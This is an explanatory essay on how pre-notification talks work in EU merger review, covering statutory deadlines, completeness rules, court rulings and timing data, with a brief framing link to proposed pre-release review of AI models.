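# Pre-notification talks in EU merger review, and whether AI testing before release would follow the same pattern

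## How an EU merger review works before and after formal notification

Merger control is the system by which public authorities examine large mergers and takeovers before they happen, to stop those that would harm competition. In the European Union, the largest deals are reviewed by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The companies must formally notify the Commission and wait for its approval, and the law gives the Commission a fixed number of working days to decide. Before filing, the companies usually hold informal, confidential talks with Commission officials, which can last months in a complicated case. Lawyers call this stage pre-notification, and it has no legal deadline. Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence share the basic design of merger control, in that a developer would have to notify a regulator of a new model and delay its release for a fixed time.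 Merger control has a long record of how such a rule works in practice.

In a hypothetical case, a maker of industrial pumps signs a contract in January to buy a rival and announces the deal the same day. In February its lawyers ask the Commission to assign a case team, the group of officials who will handle the merger. Until June the two sides exchange drafts, documents and questions. In mid-June the case team tells the lawyers that the draft looks complete, and the company files the formal notification. The Commission then has a legal deadline of 25 working days to decide, counted from the next working day, and it clears the merger in the second half of July. The process takes about six months from signing to clearance, and the legal deadline covers the last five weeks.

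| Stage | What happens | Commission's legal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The companies sign the deal and often announce it | None |
| Pre-notification | The companies send drafts and documents; the case team asks questions | None |
| Formal notification | The companies file; the Commission publishes a notice | Starts on the next working day if the filing is complete |
| Phase I | Short first review of every notified merger | 25 working days, or 35 |
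| Phase II | In-depth investigation of a few mergers | 90 working days, extendable to 125 |
| Clearance | The companies may complete the merger | |

### Notification, standstill and completeness

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), known as the Merger Regulation, governs EU merger review. It covers mergers, purchases of control and some joint ventures if the companies are large enough. Under the main test, their combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Companies with sales spread across several member states can also qualify under a lower set of thresholds.

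Companies must notify such a deal before they carry it out, but no rule sets a deadline for filing, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis in the EU chapter of Chambers' practitioner guide *Merger Control 2026*. They can file without a signed contract, since a letter of intent is enough if it shows a good-faith plan to reach an agreement.

Delay still hurts the companies because the standstill obligation bans them from carrying out a merger before clearance. The ban also applies before notification, so they cannot start combining their businesses during the months of pre-notification. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking it. It fined Altice, a telecoms group, €124.5 million for carrying out its purchase of PT Portugal before notifying it, and the Court of Justice later cut the fine to €115.5 million. Companies may prepare for a merger, however.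 In a 2018 case about Ernst & Young's takeover of KPMG Denmark, the Court of Justice held that only steps contributing to a lasting change of control count as carrying out a merger.

The ban has two exceptions. A company making a public takeover bid may buy the shares if it notifies the Commission without delay and does not vote with them, though the Commission can let it vote to protect the value of its investment. The Commission can also exempt an individual deal. According to Chambers, it does so only in exceptional cases, when the merger clearly poses no threat to competition and one of the companies would otherwise suffer serious harm such as bankruptcy.

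Filing starts the statutory clock only if the notification is complete. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/914* (2023), in force since September 2023, a notification takes effect on the day the Commission receives it, unless information is missing "in any material respect". In that case the Commission must tell the companies in writing without delay, in a letter lawyers call a declaration of incompleteness. The notification then takes effect on the day the missing information arrives, and the working days before that do not count.

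The Commission also treats incorrect or misleading information as incomplete. If facts change after filing in a way that could significantly affect the assessment, it may treat the notification as incomplete and move the effective date to the day it learns of the change. The companies must supply contact details for other firms in the market, and the Commission may declare a notification incomplete even for a small defect, such as listing general mailboxes instead of addresses for named people.

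Larger disputes about completeness concern how markets are defined. Companies notify an ordinary merger on the Form CO, the standard form annexed to the implementing regulation. They must set out every plausible definition of the markets in which they do business, including definitions they reject. A pump maker might think it competes in a European market for all pumps, while an official might find a national market for chemical pumps plausible. If the merging companies overlap in that narrower market, they may have to provide data on it too. The Commission's decision on whether a Form CO is complete therefore depends partly on its judgement about how to analyse the merger.

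### The deadlines after filing

Phase I begins on the working day after the Commission receives a complete notification. It lasts up to 25 working days, or 35 if a member state asks to take over the case or the companies offer remedies, which are changes they promise in order to get the merger cleared, such as selling a business. The companies must offer any remedies within 20 working days of filing. By the end of Phase I, the Commission must clear the merger, with or without conditions, find that the deal falls outside the law, or open Phase II because it has "serious doubts" about the effect on competition. According to Chambers, 3% of notified mergers have gone to Phase II.

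Phase II lasts 90 working days from the day the Commission opens it. The limit rises to 105 only if the companies first offer remedies on or after working day 55. The companies may also ask once, within the first 15 working days, for more time, and the Commission may extend the period at any point with their agreement. These extensions cannot total more than 20 working days, so Phase II can last at most 125. A review that used every extension in both phases would take 160 working days, or about 32 weeks.

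The Commission can also suspend its review deadline if a company fails to answer a request for information on time. It does this by demanding the answer in a formal decision, and the suspension runs from the missed date until the company answers in full.

If the Commission takes no decision by the end of Phase I or Phase II, the Merger Regulation treats the merger as cleared and the standstill obligation ends. This rule, called deemed clearance, means the Commission bears the risk of its own delay. The rule does not apply during pre-notification, so if a case team leaves a draft Form CO unanswered for a month, the merger is not cleared and the standstill obligation continues.

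The Commission adopted new Merger Guidelines in December 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), but these deadlines did not change. The guidelines concern how the Commission judges a merger's effects on competition, and they cannot amend the Council regulation that sets the deadlines. They apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, however long before that date the talks began, so for companies in talks at the turn of the year, the filing date also determines which guidelines the Commission uses.

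### Pre-notification step by step

The European Commission's implementing regulation covers pre-notification in one recital and a few paragraphs of instructions to the Form CO. There the Commission describes the talks as a voluntary "service" to the companies and invites them to use it in all normal cases. For the working detail, it refers them to the *Best Practices on the conduct of EC merger control proceedings* (2004) of DG Competition, the Commission department that reviews mergers. DG Competition wrote the Best Practices while an earlier Merger Regulation was still in force, but they remain the reference. They create no rights or obligations, so the time periods in them are not binding.

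A company begins by asking for a case team. In 2004 DG Competition wanted this request to include a short memorandum on the background to the deal, the markets involved and the likely effect on competition. Companies now use a standard request form on the Commission's website, according to Chambers. DG Competition asks companies to make first contact at least two weeks before they expect to file, and earlier in complex cases.

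Next the company often sends a briefing paper on the deal, and one or more calls or meetings follow. DG Competition wants papers at least three working days before a meeting. It also prefers companies to bring business staff who can explain how the market works, as well as lawyers.

Most of the work in pre-notification goes into the draft Form CO. Chambers reports that finished forms often run to more than 100 pages, and in complex cases to more than 1,000 without the annexes. Once the company has sent a substantially complete draft, the case team normally needs five working days to comment, and more if the draft is long. It then sends questions, and the company submits a revised draft. The Best Practices don't limit the number of drafts. The five working days are an estimate, and the Best Practices give the company no remedy if officials take longer.

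Internal documents are part of the exchange from early on. For a complete Form CO the companies must hand over:

- minutes of board and shareholder meetings at which they discussed the deal;
- studies and presentations that went to the board or shareholders and assess the deal;
- similar papers from the last two years about any of the affected markets.

DG Competition recommends sending such material as early as possible in pre-notification. The Commission often asks for much more, including the emails of key individuals. According to Chambers, this happens even in cases that end in Phase I.

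The company can also ask the case team to waive the requirement to provide information that the company cannot reasonably get or that the European Commission does not need for the case. It makes the request, with reasons, in the draft Form CO, and the Commission says it normally replies within five working days. The Commission expects the talks to reduce the amount of information required significantly in most cases. A waiver covers only what the notification must contain, so the Commission can still ask for the same information during the formal review.

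The talks also cover the merits of the merger. DG Competition says one purpose is to identify possible "theories of harm" early, meaning the ways in which a merger might damage competition. It advises companies to disclose even markets that they think are unaffected, and to raise at this stage any efficiencies they want credit for, such as lower costs that would benefit customers. *Scale on up*, a note by the law firm Weil on the revised Merger Guidelines, says the Commission has since encouraged companies again to discuss efficiencies early, including during pre-notification.

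Pre-notification ends when the case team thinks the draft notification is complete and informally tells the company that it may file. Companies ordinarily wait for this signal. DG Competition says that it will in principle confirm that a draft is adequate or identify the material gaps, but this confirmation is not binding, and it may still declare the notification incomplete after filing.

DG Competition reported in 2004 that companies whose notifications it had declared incomplete had usually held very limited pre-notification talks or none. It gave no figures, and companies that skip the talks may differ in other ways, such as how experienced their advisers are, so it is unclear how much the talks themselves helped. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the same officials read both the draft and the final form.

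### The simplified procedure

Most mergers go through little of this. The Commission has a simplified procedure for deals that are unlikely to harm competition, typically because the companies do not compete or have small market shares. The current rules come from a 2023 notice that replaced one from 2013, according to the European Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines* page. A merger generally qualifies if the companies' combined share is below 20% wherever they compete and below 30% wherever one could supply the other. The Commission can raise these limits to 25% and 35% at the companies' request. It can also return a merger to the normal procedure if it sees a possible problem, such as one company's plan to expand into the other's market.

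The companies then file a Short Form CO, which is mostly multiple-choice questions and tables. The legal deadline is the same 25 working days, but decisions usually come around working day 16, according to *The 2023 Merger Simplification Package*, a Commission policy brief by Sanchez Carrillo, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2023). Pre-notification may take only a week or two.

The Commission now advises companies to file without prior talks in two groups of "super-simplified" cases. These are joint ventures active only outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and deals between companies whose activities neither overlap nor connect. In 2004 DG Competition recommended talks even for mergers that looked harmless, so the Best Practices are out of date on this point.

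Sanchez Carrillo and colleagues expected the 2023 changes to bring at least 80% of notified mergers under the simplified procedure. In 2025 the procedure covered just over 90% of the mergers that the Commission approved in Phase I, according to Chambers. So only a small minority of mergers go through long pre-notification talks, though these are the ones most likely to harm competition.

### Off the clock and out of view

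Pre-notification differs from formal review in two ways that are easy to run together. It is off the clock, because no legal deadline runs while it lasts. It is also out of view: third parties, the public and the courts cannot see or challenge what happens in it. The Commission commits itself to discussing a planned merger before notification "in strict confidence", and several things that let outsiders take part begin only with filing:

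- The Commission publishes the fact of the notification, with the names of the companies, their countries of origin, the type of deal and the sectors involved. It also puts a summary of up to 500 words, which the companies write, on its website.
- Customers, suppliers, competitors and anyone else with an interest can respond to the notice. The Commission also normally begins its own market inquiry at this point, mostly through written questions to other firms. Third parties who show a sufficient interest can apply for a formal hearing of their views.
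- National competition authorities receive a copy of the notification and have 15 working days to ask for the case.
- The Commission has to end each phase with a formal decision, and the EU's courts can review those decisions. The same goes for a formal decision ordering a company to hand over information. A question that a case team asks about a draft Form CO is part of a voluntary exchange, and leaves a court with nothing comparable to review.

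Pre-notification is less open to outsiders than formal review, but the difference is one of degree. In formal review, oral hearings are not public, outsiders get at most an edited version of the Commission's objections, and only the companies involved in the merger can ask to see the file. During pre-notification, the market may know about the merger from the day the companies announce it, and a worried competitor can write to the Commission uninvited. But outsiders cannot learn what the case team has asked, what the companies have answered, or whether the plan has changed as a result.

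DG Competition may also informally contact other firms in the market before notification, in what it describes as exceptional cases, if the deal is already public and the merging companies have had a chance to comment on the idea. The firms it contacts then see part of the pre-notification process, but the legal deadlines for the review have not yet started.

One part of the period before notification has deadlines, though the Merger Regulation does not provide for public notice of it. Before notifying, companies can ask to move a case from the Commission to a national authority, or from several national authorities to the Commission. The Council of the European Union set deadlines for these requests. A member state has 15 working days to agree or object. Where the companies want the case to go to a national authority, the Commission must decide within 25 working days of receiving the request,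 or the request succeeds by default. EU law can therefore set deadlines before filing, but it does so only for the choice of authority.

### What a company can do about a slow case team

A company that thinks its case team is stalling can file its notification without the Commission's permission, because the talks are voluntary and the company chooses when to notify. Filing forces the Commission to act. Unless it declares the notification incomplete, the deadline runs, and the merger is deemed cleared if the deadline passes without a decision.

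A company that files against the case team's advice risks having its notification declared incomplete. DG Competition may give a company one or two days to fix omissions found after filing, but not if they immediately hinder the investigation. A filing made against advice will probably have gaps that the case team has already pointed out. If the Commission accepts the form as complete but cannot resolve its doubts within the 25 or 35 working days of Phase I, it has to open Phase II.

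Without filing, the company can press the case team to say in what material respects the draft is incomplete, which DG Competition has said it will do in principle. It can also ask for waivers of the requirements that are causing the delay. Taking a complaint beyond the case team is harder. The regular progress meetings that senior officials normally chair take place only after notification. The Best Practices also direct procedural complaints to the Hearing Officer, who safeguards the companies' right to a fair hearing, but the examples in that passage (access to the file, time to answer the Commission's objections, the testing of remedies) all come from the formal review. It is unclear from the text whether a Hearing Officer would take up a complaint about slow pre-notification talks.

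Going to court is a poor way to challenge delays in a merger review. Under the EU treaties, a company can sue an institution for failing to act only if the institution had a duty to act, and the Commission has no duty to finish pre-notification talks by any particular date. A declaration that a notification is incomplete is easier to challenge, because it is a written act that delays the deadline, and a court might agree to review it. But litigation is slow, and few merger agreements would survive a two-year wait for a ruling. The Commission prohibited the biotechnology company Illumina's purchase of GRAIL in September 2022, and the Court of Justice did not rule until September 2024 that the Commission had never had the power to review the deal.

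## Why companies and the Commission do the work before the deadline starts

Phase I lasts 25 working days whether the merging companies overlap in two markets or in two hundred. For that reason, according to Chambers, the Commission tends to "front-load" its review into pre-notification. The companies usually go along with this, and an argument about incentives explains why:

1. After filing, the Commission has a fixed time to decide.
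2. The Commission may have to defend its decision in court, so it wants solid evidence before the time runs out.
3. It also judges whether a filing is complete, so it can ask for that evidence before the deadline starts.
4. The companies cannot close the deal without clearance, and they or their lawyers will deal with the same officials again. They may also prefer long talks to a Phase II investigation.
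5. The companies therefore rarely insist on filing, and much of the review happens before the deadline starts.

### What the Commission gains from waiting

Christopher Cook reported in *Real review timetables under the EU Merger Regulation* (2017) that major merger decisions could exceed 500 pages, three to four times their length around 2001. The deadlines had hardly changed, so some of the extra work had to come before filing. Much of Cook's account rests on his experience as a partner at Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that represents merging companies.

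In complex cases, the Commission's Chief Economist Team routinely asks for large datasets during pre-notification, according to *Economic evidence and analysis at the early stages of EU merger control*, a practitioner's post on a Wolters Kluwer blog. The requests typically cover past sales to customers, bids, and each product's price, margin and costs over a long period. Processing and testing this data could easily use up a 25-day review.

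When the private equity firm Blackstone took over Acetex, a maker of acetic acid, the companies and the Commission did this work after filing. Salonen (2007) described in *Retrospect* how economists on both sides ran studies during the formal review, and how the Commission repeated some of the companies' work. The merger went to Phase II before the Commission cleared it. Salonen thought earlier talks would probably have avoided this, though one case can't establish that.

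Officials also lose little by asking an extra question while no deadline is running. Cook complained that case teams sometimes make burdensome requests of marginal relevance to gain time. He added that companies in complex cases often suspect officials of keeping harmless issues open as leverage. These are one side's impressions. Cook thought the talks had grown longer because the Commission wanted more information, not because officials worked slowly. In his experience, they had if anything become faster at reviewing drafts.

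### What the companies gain from waiting

Companies don't file as soon as they can, even though the standstill obligation makes delay expensive for them. One reason is that a longer pre-notification may reduce the risk of a Phase II investigation, as Chambers notes.

Companies that expect to need remedies have a further reason to start early, because in pre-notification they can take months to work out which business to sell and on what terms. If serious doubts look likely, DG Competition offers the companies a meeting within the first 15 working days after filing. A company that first learns of the problem at that meeting may have only five working days left before the deadline for offering remedies.

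According to Salonen, early talks also give the companies more control over when the deal becomes public and let them drop it quietly. Once a filed case reaches Phase II, they have to satisfy the Commission that they have abandoned the merger, or it can still issue a decision. Salonen also claimed that early talks could cut a 110-day review to less than a month, but that comparison leaves out the time spent on the talks.

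The companies also want to stay on good terms with the case team, which will handle the filing. Many companies rarely merge, but their lawyers may meet the same officials several times a year. According to Cook, companies usually answer even unreasonable requests, because that is easier than arguing. They take a dispute to senior officials or the Hearing Officer only in exceptional circumstances, usually with limited success. Cook described the Hearing Officer's powers in such disputes as limited.

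### A worked example: filing on day 10 or day 95

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the legal time limits. Two companies announce a merger on day 0. The case team needs 120 working days before it can write a clearance decision that would survive a court challenge. The companies can file on day 10 or day 95.

If the companies file on day 95, the case team has 25 days of work left. It finishes that work in Phase I and clears the merger on day 120.

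If the companies file on day 10 and the case team accepts the form as complete, Phase I ends on day 35 with 85 days of work still to do. The Commission could clear the merger on the evidence it has and risk losing in court. It could also let the deadline pass, in which case the merger would go through without a decision. Its safer choice is to open Phase II, which runs to day 125, or to day 160 with every extension.

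The case team can also declare the early filing incomplete. The companies must then still answer the same questions from the same officials, and clearance comes on day 120 at the earliest.

| Filing | Decision | Result for the companies | Result for the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10, accepted | Day 125 to 160, after Phase II | They have a latest date for the decision, but face an in-depth investigation | It must finish 85 days of work under a deadline |
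| Day 10, incomplete | Day 120 or later | They have no deadline and have annoyed the case team | It keeps its time, but must justify the rejection in writing |
| Day 95 | Day 120, in Phase I | They probably avoid Phase II, but had no legal limit on the talks | It finishes the work without Phase II |

Waiting to file is risky for the companies. If the case team asks for another round of data and the filing slips from day 95 to day 140, clearance comes on day 165. That is later than the last possible date if they had filed early and the case team had accepted the filing.

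The Commission may still open Phase II after long talks. If the companies file on day 95, a full-length Phase II of 125 working days would end on day 245. If the probability of Phase II after a late filing is p, the review ends on day 120 + 125p on average, compared with day 160 after an early filing, so filing late is faster on average if p is below 32%. If Phase II took only the basic 90 days, the review would end on day 120 + 90p on average after a late filing and day 125 after an early one, and filing late would be faster only if p were below about 6%.

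How long companies are willing to spend in pre-notification talks therefore depends heavily on how long Phase II takes. In 2017 Cook wrote that Phase II routinely took 125 working days or more, and that cases decided within the basic 90 had "all but disappeared". This calculation leaves out other reasons companies may want to avoid Phase II, such as its cost and the risk that the Commission will prohibit the merger.

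A simple merger needing 20 days of work would fit inside Phase I, so the companies would do best to file at once. If talks were long only because time is short after filing, simple mergers should need almost no talks.

### How court rulings added to the work

How much evidence the Commission needs depends partly on the EU courts. In 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), the lower of the EU's two main courts, annulled three Commission decisions blocking mergers within five months.

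The first concerned Airtours, a British package-holiday company that wanted to buy its rival First Choice. Airtours announced its bid and filed on the same day, 29 April 1999, according to the Court of First Instance's *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002). The Commission prohibited the deal less than five months later. Airtours had submitted its last set of remedies a week before the decision, and the Commission rejected them as too late.

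The Commission had argued that the merger would create collective dominance, in which a few large firms can keep prices high by acting alike without any agreement. The court ruled that the Commission "did not adequately show" this, according to Agence Europe's *Court annuls Commission decision to refuse to authorise Airtours/First Choice merger* (2002).

In October the Court of First Instance (2002) annulled the Commission's ban on a merger between Schneider and Legrand, two French electrical groups, holding that the Commission had not explained its objections clearly enough for the companies to propose suitable remedies in time. Three days later the court annulled the ban on a merger between the packaging company Tetra Laval and Sidel, a maker of bottling machines. Agence Europe reported that the Commission had made manifest errors in that case and overestimated the harm to competition.

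The law firm WilmerHale said in *After Three Losses, Super Mario Strikes Back* that the judgments gave a picture of carelessly compiled evidence and hasty decisions. Mario Monti, the competition commissioner and the "Super Mario" of the title, said in a speech that Cook quotes that the Commission's enquiries would have to be "more extensive and detailed than at present". He planned to appoint a chief economist and have an internal panel challenge the case team's reasoning in Phase II, according to Agence Europe's *Mario Monti puts ongoing reforms regarding competition into perspective*.

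The EU also changed the law so that Phase II could run up to 35 working days longer. The basic length of Phase I stayed much the same, so a company that wanted clearance in Phase I had more reason to supply its evidence before filing.

These rulings all concerned prohibitions, and a cautious Commission could have responded by clearing more mergers. That became less safe when the Court of First Instance (2006) annulled the Commission's clearance of Sony BMG, a joint venture combining most of the recorded-music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann. Impala, an association of 2,500 independent music companies, had challenged the clearance, and the court criticised the Commission for an "extremely cursory examination" of one of the main risks. The Commission had to review the merger again, and cleared it a second time in October 2007.

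Sony and Bertelsmann appealed, and the Court of Justice (2008) set aside the 2006 ruling because the lower court had made several legal errors, including demanding too much of the companies' evidence. But the Court of Justice rejected their argument that the Commission should presume a merger to be lawful. The Commission must meet the same standard of proof to clear a merger as to prohibit one, and a court can annul a clearance for inadequate reasoning.

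Cook concluded that the Commission "cannot simply drop issues that do not raise concern", which goes somewhat further than the ruling. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 10 July 2008* (2008), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission need not give precise reasons on points that seem plainly irrelevant or secondary. It said that requiring such reasons would be hard to reconcile with the short deadlines.

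Lawyers at the time also saw the appeal ruling as a relief for the Commission. Hirsbrunner and Köckritz (2008) thought it largely restored the procedural position that existed before Impala, and the law firm Gibson Dunn (2008) thought it lowered the risk of appeals by third parties.

The standard of proof came up again in a case about a British mobile phone merger. In 2020 the General Court required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm, which is stricter than "more likely than not". The Court of Justice rejected that test three years later, according to its press release *The General Court must rule once more* (2023). Chillin'Competition's blog post *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023) concluded that the judgment would bring "no revolution" in EU merger control.

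### Where the court explanation falls short

Cook accepted that the courts had contributed to longer reviews, but raised two objections to treating them as the whole cause.

His first objection is that pre-notification also grew longer for simple mergers. More than 70% of notified mergers went through the simplified procedure, in which the Commission clears the merger without writing a reasoned decision. That leaves little for a court to criticise, although Cook understood that case teams write an internal note of their reasons.

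The second objection is that pre-notification kept getting longer in the decade after the main rulings of 2002 and 2006, even though Cook saw no clear change in the courts' demands over that period. If anything, the 2008 judgment should have slowed the trend.

The timing objection is the weaker one, because an organisation can take years to adjust to a court defeat. The Commission appointed its first chief economist in 2003, and the blog post about data requests described the practice as still spreading in the following decade.

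The evidence from simple mergers is harder to explain away, and it counts against both the court explanation and part of the incentive argument. These reviews should fit comfortably within 25 working days, so a shortage of time after filing cannot account for long talks. Officials' discretion over whether a filing is complete may be a better explanation. Cook wrote that even the Short Form CO required companies to provide information on every plausible alternative market, and that officials routinely asked for more. The companies do most of the work of answering, so officials have little reason to stop asking.

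Cook thought that some companies had chosen longer talks to avoid Phase II, but too few to affect the averages much. From 2011 to 2016, only 69 of 1,709 Phase I clearances (4%) involved remedies, and he took that as a rough upper limit on the number of such cases. The limit may be too low, because a company could also use long talks to win clearance without remedies. But avoiding Phase II cannot explain longer talks in simple mergers, which face little risk of it.

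*Spamming the regulator*, an article on lobbying in EU merger cases, argues that companies under investigation now often exploit the Commission's limited staffing by doing something like "spamming" it. If so, the volume of material that Cook attributes to officials' requests may be partly or entirely the companies' own doing.

### Competing mergers and the rush to file

Companies sometimes have a strong reason to file early. When two mergers affect the same markets at about the same time, the Commission gives priority to the one notified first. It assesses that merger on the market as it stands. It assesses the second as if the first had already gone ahead, which can mean assessing it in a market with fewer competitors.

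In 2011 Seagate wanted to buy Samsung's hard disk business, and Western Digital wanted to buy Hitachi's. Western Digital began pre-notification talks first, but Seagate filed one day earlier, according to Mondaq's *Competition General Court cases to follow*. The Commission opened Phase II investigations of both deals on the same day. It cleared Seagate's deal without conditions in October, in *Seagate/HDD Business of Samsung* (2011), and cleared Western Digital's in November, in *Western Digital Irland/Viviti Technologies* (2011).

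The Commission cleared Western Digital's deal only with conditions. It had treated Seagate and Samsung as already merged, and found that Western Digital's deal would leave three competitors in some parts of the market, according to RBB's *European Commission clears Western Digital's acquisition of Hitachi's hard disk drive business* (2011). The two deals also differed in other ways, so the order of filing may not fully explain the different outcomes. Western Digital took the matter to the General Court.

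A company that fears being overtaken may therefore file against the case team's advice. But if the officials declare the form incomplete, the company may still not secure first place, so their judgement can affect which merger comes first.

Cook suggested that the Commission could instead give priority to the first merger announced publicly, which would remove the reason to rush. But the existing priority rule does little to shorten talks in general, because competing mergers are rare. Cook listed only a handful of sets of competing mergers in which the Commission had applied it.

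### More of the work follows filing in the United States

American merger review also has a filing, a waiting period and a ban on closing the deal in the meantime, but more of the work comes after the filing. A practitioner writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, calls the EU system "front-loaded" and the American one "back-loaded".

American agencies have less reason than the Commission to hold up a filing, because they can get more time after it and do not have to write a reasoned decision to let a merger through. The first waiting period in the United States is usually 30 days. If the agency wants to investigate further, it issues a second request, a large demand for documents and data, and the companies must wait until they have complied and a further period has passed. They may also sign a timing agreement that gives the agency longer.

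The American approach is not necessarily faster. According to the Mondaq note, second requests are more frequent than Phase II investigations, and their timing is hard to predict. Cook complained about wasted effort. He thought companies in EU cases spent far more time discussing markets where nobody ever found a problem. Neither source gives figures for this comparison.

### When review should move off the clock

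If the incentive argument is right, there are five conditions under which review work will move to before the deadline starts. The pressure to move it should be greatest where the work would take far longer than the time allowed.

- **A binding deadline.** A reviewer that can easily get more time after filing has less need to gather evidence beforehand, as in the United States.
- **A ban on proceeding.** Companies that could close the deal without clearance would have little reason to answer months of questions before filing.
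- **Reviewer discretion over the start.** If any filing started the deadline, the companies in the example could file on day 10 and force the Commission to clear the merger or open Phase II. This discretion also gives officials leverage in simple cases, where they have enough time.
- **Repeated dealings.** Companies and lawyers who expect to meet the same officials again have a reason to cooperate even when they think a request is unreasonable.
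- **Confidentiality.** Companies can discuss weaknesses and possible remedies more freely when competitors cannot follow the talks. This is probably the least essential condition, since a company facing Phase II might accept long talks even in public.

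## How long pre-notification lasts: timing data and official records

If review work moves to the period before the deadline starts to run, that period should be long, and longest in difficult cases. This is hard to check because only the Commission and the companies know when their talks began. Outsiders usually use the announcement-to-notification time instead, which runs from the day the companies announced the merger to the day they filed. Lawyers at two firms have collected these figures, and the Commission has published a few averages from its own files.

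### Cook's figures for 2000 to 2016

Cook's 2017 article discussed the causes of long reviews, but it was mainly a study of how long they took. For Phase I, he picked six years and counted the calendar days from announcement to filing for every decision where he could find the dates. He left out mergers with a gap of five days or less or of more than 300 days. This gave him 1,160 of 1,857 decisions over the six years, or 62%, including 248 of 352 in 2016. Coverage was lowest in 2014, at 161 of 333.

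| Phase I decisions | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal procedure, average days | 53 | 60 | 81 | 90 | 90 | 112 |
| Simplified procedure, average days | n/a | 46 | 58 | 75 | 58 | 65 |
| All cases, average days | 54 | 53 | 71 | 82 | 69 | 83 |
| Share of cases above 100 days | 11% | 14% | 24% | 27% | 21% | 32% |

The average gap for normal cases more than doubled in 16 years. For simplified cases, it rose from 46 days in 2005 to 65 in 2016, though it jumped to 75 in 2014 and fell back the year after. Gaps of 150 to 300 days also became more common. Cook found 10 mergers with gaps that long for 2000, about 5% of his sample, and 34 for 2016, about 14%.

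Part of the rise in the separate rows for normal and simplified cases could come from reclassification. The EU introduced the simplified procedure in 2000 and widened it several times. Suppose normal cases average 90 days and simplified cases 50, and a new rule moves some 70-day mergers from the normal group to the simplified one. Both averages go up, even though no merger takes longer. Reclassification doesn't affect the figure for all cases, which still rose by about half, from 54 days to 83. It therefore can't explain the whole trend, though it may exaggerate the doubling for normal cases.

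The sample also leans towards bigger and harder mergers. The 2016 averages imply that about 38% of the sample went through the normal procedure. Across all mergers notified that year, the share was about 30%, according to figures in the European Commission's *Evaluation of procedural and jurisdictional aspects of EU merger control* (2021). This difference is to be expected, since companies are more likely to announce large deals publicly. Correcting the share to 30% would lower the overall average only slightly, from 83 days to about 79.

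The skewed sample does undermine one of Cook's remarks. He pointed out that the share of Phase I cases that took more than 100 days (32%) had overtaken the share of cases under the normal procedure, which would mean that some simplified mergers took that long too. But he was comparing a share of his sample with a share of all notifications. His sample included enough normal cases to account for every long wait. Some simplified mergers probably did take more than 100 days, but these figures don't establish it.

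Phase II investigations are rarer, so Cook used every case since 1990 with known dates, 131 of 202 decisions. He gave the average time before filing and the average total time from announcement to decision. Subtracting the first from the second gives the average time after filing.

| Year of filing, Phase II cases | Days before filing | Days after filing | Total | Share before filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
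| 1990–1995 | 54 | 152 | 206 | 26% |
| 1996–2000 | 74 | 156 | 230 | 32% |
| 2001–2005 | 102 | 178 | 280 | 36% |
| 2006–2010 | 104 | 186 | 290 | 36% |
| 2011–2016 | 127 | 210 | 337 | 38% |

Phase II reviews lengthened by 73 days before filing and 58 days after it. Because both stages grew, the figures don't show work simply moving from the formal stage to the informal one before filing. Cook thought longer extensions and suspended deadlines very likely explained the growth after filing.

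Two of Cook's comparisons make pre-notification look longer than his own tables do, though this doesn't affect the averages themselves. He wrote that average pre-notification in Phase I exceeded the legal review period of 25 working days "by a factor of more than three". That is true only if 83 calendar days are divided by 25 working days. Twenty-five working days is 35 calendar days, so the factor is about 2.4. He also wrote that pre-notification in Phase II cases almost equalled the time spent under the statutory clock, but his averages were 127 days before filing and 210 after. He may have mixed calendar and working days here too, by comparing the 127 days with the Phase II maximum of 125 working days.

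### Errors in the starting date

Companies can announce a deal well before they contact the Commission. Some are in no hurry to file, for example because another condition for closing will take longer than EU clearance. Cook thought this was the likely reason companies filed some harmless mergers long after announcing them. Even companies in a hurry need time to collect market data and write a first paper. Cook deliberately counted that time because he wanted to know how long companies wait before they can file. He accepted that the first substantive submission might be a better starting date from the Commission's point of view, since officials can do little before it arrives.

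In other cases the talks start before the announcement, so the announcement date doesn't capture them. Companies that expect a difficult review, or want to close soon after announcing, often approach the Commission in confidence first. Cook's raw data included several mergers that the companies announced and filed on the same day, such as Airtours' bid for First Choice in 1999. He considered it virtually impossible to file without earlier talks, so these cases must have had talks that the dates don't show. He thought missing talks were a more common problem than idle time, but he based this on experience rather than a count.

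Dropping gaps of five days or less removes the obvious errors but not the subtler ones. If two companies talk to the Commission secretly for three months, announce their merger and file 20 days later, they still appear in the data as a 20-day case.

Cook set the 300-day limit to exclude mergers that had sat idle, but it is a bigger problem now than it was in 2017. In 2025, the average gap before filing in one group of difficult cases was about 10 months, or just over 300 days. Repeating his study today with the same limit would exclude many of the mergers with the longest talks.

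The filing date causes less trouble, because in Cook's experience companies rarely wait once the case team has told them they may file.

A measurement error distorts a trend only if the error changes over time. Cook saw no reason why the gap between announcement and first submission should have grown. If more companies now begin confidential talks before they announce, the true increase is larger than the measured one. If companies now take longer to prepare their first drafts, perhaps because the Commission expects more in them, some of the measured increase is drafting time. The system would still be placing that burden on companies, but officials would not be reviewing anything during that time.

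### Difficult cases in Dechert's tracker

More recent figures come from the Dechert Antitrust Merger Investigation Timing Tracker (*DAMITT*), compiled quarterly by lawyers at the law firm Dechert who also advise companies on merger control. In the EU, it covers cases from 2011 onward that the Commission cleared in Phase I with remedies or investigated in Phase II. It measures the time from announcement to decision, so the weaknesses of the announcement date also affect these figures.

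In 2025 the Commission concluded 11 such cases, according to Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* (2026). Nine were Phase I clearances with remedies. These took 11.9 months on average, about 10 of them before notification. All but two took more than eight months. The legal limit for a Phase I review with remedies is 35 working days, or about 1.6 months.

The other two cases went to Phase II, and the Commission cleared both without conditions. They took an average of 15.5 months, 8.4 before notification and 7.1 after.

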